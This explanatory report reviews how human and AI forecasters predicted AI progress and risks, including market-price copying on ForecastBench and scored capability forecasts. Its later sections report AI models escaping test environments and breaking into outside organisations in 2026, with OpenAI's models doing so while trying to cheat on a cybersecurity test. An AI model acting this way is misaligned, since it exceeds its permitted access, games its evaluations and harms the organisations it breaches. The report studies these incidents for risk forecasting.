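Some models did well on market questions on ForecastBench's main leaderboard by copying the recent market price included in the prompt. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that 26 of 122 matched exactly. Copying is a sensible way to get a good score because market prices are usually accurate, but it does not show that a model could have produced the forecast on its own.

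Dominus checked whether newer systems forecast more accurately than the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate. With so many tests, a few entries would appear to beat the market by luck, but none did after a correction for this. This comparison uses a price about ten days newer than the one in the prompt, which makes the test harder. But 204 of 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying even the older price.

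Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Without the correction, both beat it by a statistically significant margin. Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair because other people had already singled out these two. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but it holds less well for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for its high score on the same leaderboard.

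BLF's test also compared language models with the market price on 200 questions from late 2025. BLF had a Brier score of about 0.026 and the price alone had 0.034, but a gap of this size could be chance. All the questions had closed before the test. The search tools filtered out later pages, but an audit found later information in 1.5% of the remaining results.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It estimates that leading models add almost no information to the price of a heavily traded market, and that larger models add no more than smaller ones. Tiwari and colleagues did find a gain, and the models contributed more where fewer people took part. The results are compatible if models mainly supply information that a busy market already has. In that case, models could help more with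 a thinly traded question about AI danger than with an election market. Neither study shows what happens when there is no market.

Removing the price from the prompt only partly solves the problem, because a system with web search can look the price up. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to its explanation of one forecast, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

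### Accuracy by subject

Accuracy also depends on the subject of the question. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 questions from January to July 2025. The models first answered without search or market prices, then with up to ten news extracts from before each question's creation date. The table shows the average share of correct yes/no answers across the four models.

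| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Each subject had only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's result by four percentage points. The high figure for geopolitics may partly reflect questions about feared events that did not happen, which a cautious forecaster gets right without much insight. The study's Brier scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions correctly but scored 0.40. If its stated probabilities had matched its answers, it could have scored no worse than 0.34. The model may have reported confidence in its answer where the researchers expected the probability of a yes.

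The errors that models made after reading news are more informative for forecasting new dangers. On one question, headlines about a likely rise in tariffs on China led a model to change a correct no to a wrong yes, although no government had acted. Another question was about when applications would open for MATS, an academic programme. The news extracts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about that instead. A search for break-ins by AI agents could cause a similar mistake by returning stories about criminals who used AI, which the question excludes. Newer systems filter their search results, but the filter would have to distinguish between these two kinds of break-in.

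### Conditional questions

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens, such as a break-in if developers give agents unrestricted internet access. Policymakers often need these forecasts to choose between actions. They are hard to score because, if the condition is not met, there is no outcome to compare the forecast with.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on questions without precedent around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The models didn't seem to fully understand the concept. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters but expected them to improve gradually. They were working on a new test, with results due in a few months.

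Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's product guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, describes forecasting the case where the condition holds together with the case where it doesn't, so that the two forecasts stay consistent. As with the biological-risk panel's estimates, the average of the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each case, must equal the overall forecast. A system can pass this check and still get every number wrong.

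Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. For example, developers might add safeguards after seeing warning signs, so break-ins could be more common among developers with new safeguards even if the safeguards work. To study how such forecasts differ from causal effects, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved point with one change. They can then compare outcomes with and without the change, though skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to real decisions.

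### Questions with neither a price nor a data series

To measure performance without a market price, the institute ran ForecastBench's own models, without search, on the same market questions with and without the price in the prompt. Dominus reports the results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. The median was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Systems with search would probably do better, but the comparison does not include them.

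The early 2026 Metaculus contest is closer to how people would use a current system, because the bots could search and had no access to the professionals' answers. Some questions were about events with few close precedents, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026, which resolved yes. But the contest also covered petrol prices and temperature records, and Metaculus reports one average for all 99 shared questions, so either humans or bots could have had a clear advantage on the unusual questions despite the near-tie overall.

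No published test reports separate results for questions that have no close precedent, no market price and no data series. The existing contests also provide little evidence on forecasts of 1% or 3%, or on forecasts several years ahead. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an advantage over AI at forecasting several years ahead, but that good AI systems have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

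Good Judgment proposes a new contest in which public and private decision-makers choose the questions, and people and machines update their forecasts in public. To measure skill on new dangers, the organisers would also have to keep market prices out of the prompts and search results, hide each side's forecasts from the other until the questions closed, and report scores for unprecedented events separately.

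## How forecasts compared with the AI capabilities and incidents that followed

No contest has yet scored forecasts of new dangers separately, but several groups have forecast AI progress, and some of their forecasting questions have closed. A few websites also posted questions about break-ins by AI agents before the first cases became public in 2026.

### Capability forecasts since 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted how well AI systems would do on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also predicted when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group of forecasters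 had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on all four, although the two groups did about equally well across the tournament's 38 closed questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air in 2024, which suggests they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount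 was 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

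That looks like an error of about four years, but luck could explain part of it. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the forecasting question counts the best result from many models, which makes a lucky high score more likely.

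The panel also forecast METR's time horizon. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

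An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. The horizon for 50% success had doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. If the 80% horizon grew at that faster pace, it would reach nearly eight hours by the end of 2026. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The experts' two medians are consistent only if growth slows after 2026 to one doubling about every three years.

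Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten, but a bot won in September.

### The 2025 survey

People who already expected fast progress did better. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly followers of its work, to predict AI's progress in 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. Where the table shows two starting scores, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, which the organisers added several weeks after the survey opened.

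| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 or 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% or 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% or 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

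Two median forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The largest error was on Cybench, the test closest to the break-in question. Epoch AI guesses from the reasons forecasters gave that some stressed how hard the puzzles were without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same increase for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for an increase from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions give little evidence of the forecasters'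 skill. The outcomes also depend on OpenAI's judgement of its own models. The wet-lab trial found no clear increase in novices' success, so a higher risk level does not show that the models of 2025 gave novices real help in a laboratory.

The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even threefold growth from the newer figure, at the high end of what many respondents expected, would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests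 that forecasters had better data to extrapolate for test scores than for effects on society. A 2026 edition of the survey, announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, adds questions about uplift and covers the period to the end of the year.

### A short trend in cyber capability

The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. By May 2026, the newest models had exceeded that trend as well.

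A small change in the doubling time greatly changes the forecast. If task length doubles every eight months, it increases by a factor of 2.8 in one year and 8 in two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it increases by a factor of 5.9 in one year and 34 in two. A security team that used the original trend to plan two years ahead would have expected less than a quarter of the growth implied by the revised trend.

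Extending the trend still gave better forecasts than assuming no change. But a short series contains few leading models, so one unusually strong model can change the slope. The jump also appears in a separate index of models' ability to break into realistic systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the index's earlier trend.

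### Explaining the underestimates

Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations from people who study forecasting. One is that forecasters made a single error, which was to underestimate the overall pace of AI progress. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so faster progress than expected makes dozens of forecasts too low at once. If that happened between 2022 and 2026, some later forecasts should be too high and others too low.

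In the 2022 tournament, how strongly the four AI results favour the experts over the superforecasters depends on whether those results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If a single cause drove all of them, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 8.6%. The results therefore favour the experts by a factor of about 65 if they were independent, but only about 4 if they had a single cause.

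The other explanation is that starting from a base rate fails for AI. In most fields, this method is more accurate than reasoning from a big idea, but in AI the idea that larger systems keep getting better may have been the better guide. Astral Codex Ten also says that AI experts have outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, and the 2022 results fit this.

A single error is a good explanation for many low forecasts made in the same year, but a weaker one for the panel's low forecasts in late 2025 and April 2026, because by then its members could see the current scores and the earlier errors. Still, those two forecasts concerned models that appeared within a few months of each other, so a single burst of progress may explain why both were too low. Lists of failed forecasts also tend to leave out the successful ones, which makes the pattern look more consistent than it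 was.

Some forecasts instead overestimated progress, including the 2025 survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. Within months, however, several new models had exceeded expectations, according to the same blog.

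The case against base rates is strongest for those that assume the status quo will continue, because they give forecasts that are too low whenever a quantity keeps doubling. A recent doubling time is also a base rate, taken from past growth instead of past levels. It would have come closer on METR's time horizon and the UK cyber tasks, though it would still have underestimated progress on the cyber tasks. Outdated information also contributed to some errors. The panel in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected models to match top virologists after 2030, but a comparison run after the survey found that they had already done so.

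Automated forecasters may have the same weakness. Telling the Future (2026) describes how they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing the system to assume fast progress doesn't work, because it merely raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out the implications. On the break-in question, faster progress could make agents better at intrusion but also improve monitoring, and a general increase ignores the better monitoring. This is the experts' own account, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

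### The break-ins of 2026

The answer to the break-in question for 2026 is yes. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), calls the incident unprecedented. It says the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and that no customer data was stolen.

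Other companies' models had already broken into outside systems, but the companies had not yet disclosed it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May, which Google confirmed only in September, according to a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

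| Case | Access | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | September |
| AI agent, Australian Medicare portal | June | September |
| OpenAI's models, Hugging Face | From 11 July | 21 July |

OpenAI disclosed the break-in ten days after it began, but Google's disclosure took about four months. A company may also take time to discover what its agents have done. The forum post *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company* says that OpenAI's agents began trying to leave the test environment on 9 July, and that OpenAI reportedly didn't know about the break-in until the FBI called on 18 or 19 July.

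OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), another machine-written summary, had added Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot to the list by 10 August. It describes escapes from test environments and unauthorised activity at all four companies, but does not identify which incidents reached an outside organisation's systems. The company Irregular ran Google's test and, according to the report Willison quotes, was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some of these cases may therefore share a cause, and counting each as an independent event would overstate the evidence they provide about future rates.

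Security tests that stray outside their agreed targets came closest to what happened, out of the three reference classes considered for the break-in question. But that class gave the lowest probability, 9.5%, with the invented figures used earlier. A good forecast would have required realistic figures for the error rate and the number of tests, as well as the right reference class.

### The record in mid-2026

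At the end of June 2026, a forecaster who relied on public disclosures would have counted no break-ins, although models from at least two companies had already caused them. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 12.5% chance of a break-in in the next six months after three and a half years without one, but 33% if the record for that period includes two. The forecaster's error would have come from not knowing about the earlier cases, and no choice of prior could have revealed them.

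The public record depended heavily on what a few companies chose to report. By mid-June, METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, included 24 incidents that METR had found in public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies had anonymously shared two more. A developer could be absent from such a list because its agents were safer or just because it published less.

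The record did contain warnings. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had reported that Mythos got out of a test environment and gained unauthorized internet access. In the week it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also reported that the unreleased model involved had escaped its internal test environments on other occasions without entering another company's systems. OpenAI did not date those escapes, so a forecaster cannot tell whether announcing them earlier would have given useful notice.

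State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident* recounts an older case that was public before the question's start date. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model for 80% to 90% of the work in a hacking campaign. People directed the attack, so it would not have counted towards the break-in question, and a count limited to undirected break-ins would have left it out. But it was a strong reason to think that agents had the necessary skills.

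Counting only the public's use of agents would also have missed much of the risk. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, argues in Fortune (2026) that safety testing tied to release dates doesn't account for how extensively companies use their newest systems internally. OpenAI's break-in involved an unreleased system. A forecaster using agent activity as the number of trials would need figures for internal work and security tests, which outsiders rarely have.

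### Forecasts of break-ins made beforehand

The closest match is *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), in which Metaculus asked forecasters when an AI would get into systems outside its designated environment. On 24 November 2025, their median answer was 20 November 2028, about four months later than the July 2025 median of 10 July 2028. They gave only a 25% chance of it happening before 8 April 2027, and therefore a lower chance of it happening by the end of 2026. The first known break-ins happened less than a year after the November forecast.

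Only 16 people had answered by November. An escape into another part of a developer's own network might also count, because the question's title does not mention an outside organisation. With so few answers and such loose wording, the question is a poor basis for judging forecasters in general, but it shows that at least one group had considered the danger and expected it to happen later.

Two other questions asked whether anyone would report before 2033 that an AI system had independently gained unauthorised access to another computer system. Manifold, a website where people mostly bet play money, gave 88% in April 2025 on *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*. A similar Metaculus question stood at 95%. These high figures are compatible with a modest chance in any one year. If the yearly chance stayed constant, it would be about 24% for Manifold's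 88% by the end of 2032, about 21% for the November 2025 median date of late 2028, and roughly a third for Metaculus's 95%.

Those yearly figures are close to the 20% to 25% that Laplace's rule and its variants gave from three years without a case. A forecast of 21% for 2026 would have a Brier score of 0.62, and a forecast of one third would score 0.44. Both are worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, but an event with a 21% chance should happen about one time in five, so one outcome cannot show that 21% was wrong.

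Some related questions have scores. In December 2024, Metaculus asked whether anyone would report an independent break-in by an AI before 2025 (*Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, 2024). The 29 forecasters, with bots allowed, gave a 5% chance, and the question resolved no. The crowd scored 93 on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. But the question had only about three weeks to run, and 5% in three weeks is equivalent to about 57% a year at a constant rate, so the good score doesn't show that the crowd had judged the underlying rate well. Forecasters may have used 5% to mean "unlikely" without adjusting for the short deadline.

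In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), a question about far greater damage, Metaculus forecasters estimated the chance that an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for such a disaster before 2025. The crowd forecast was 0.5%, the question resolved no, and the forecast scored 95.1. As with any rare event, a single no doesn't show whether 0.5% was well judged or too low.

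Forecasters have expected incidents too early as well as too late. In 2023, 43 people answered the Metaculus question *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), which was about when an AI agent would first cause significant real-world harm. Their median date was 5 May 2024, and they gave a 75% chance that it would happen by 13 January 2025. Metaculus had not resolved the question several months after that date. The question may have been waiting for an administrator's decision, so the delay does not prove that no such harm had happened.

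No one appears to have published a score for any human or machine forecast of the 2026 break-ins. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the main expert survey, which ran close to the time of the break-ins, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The published highlights include questions about cybercrime losses and catastrophes but none about a first break-in. The experts made their forecasts without knowing about the break-ins at Anthropic and Google, which had not been disclosed.

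Small Manifold markets also covered damage in 2026. In May, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance of an incident causing more than $100 million in damage. In April, *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026* gave a 21% chance that an agent would seriously damage a large company whose own staff had activated it. A break-in at another organisation, without losses on that scale, would count towards neither. *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is stricter about the kind of system an AI must enter, and requires a government or international body to describe the event as a serious breach. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict the break-ins of 2026 and still have to answer no to all three questions.
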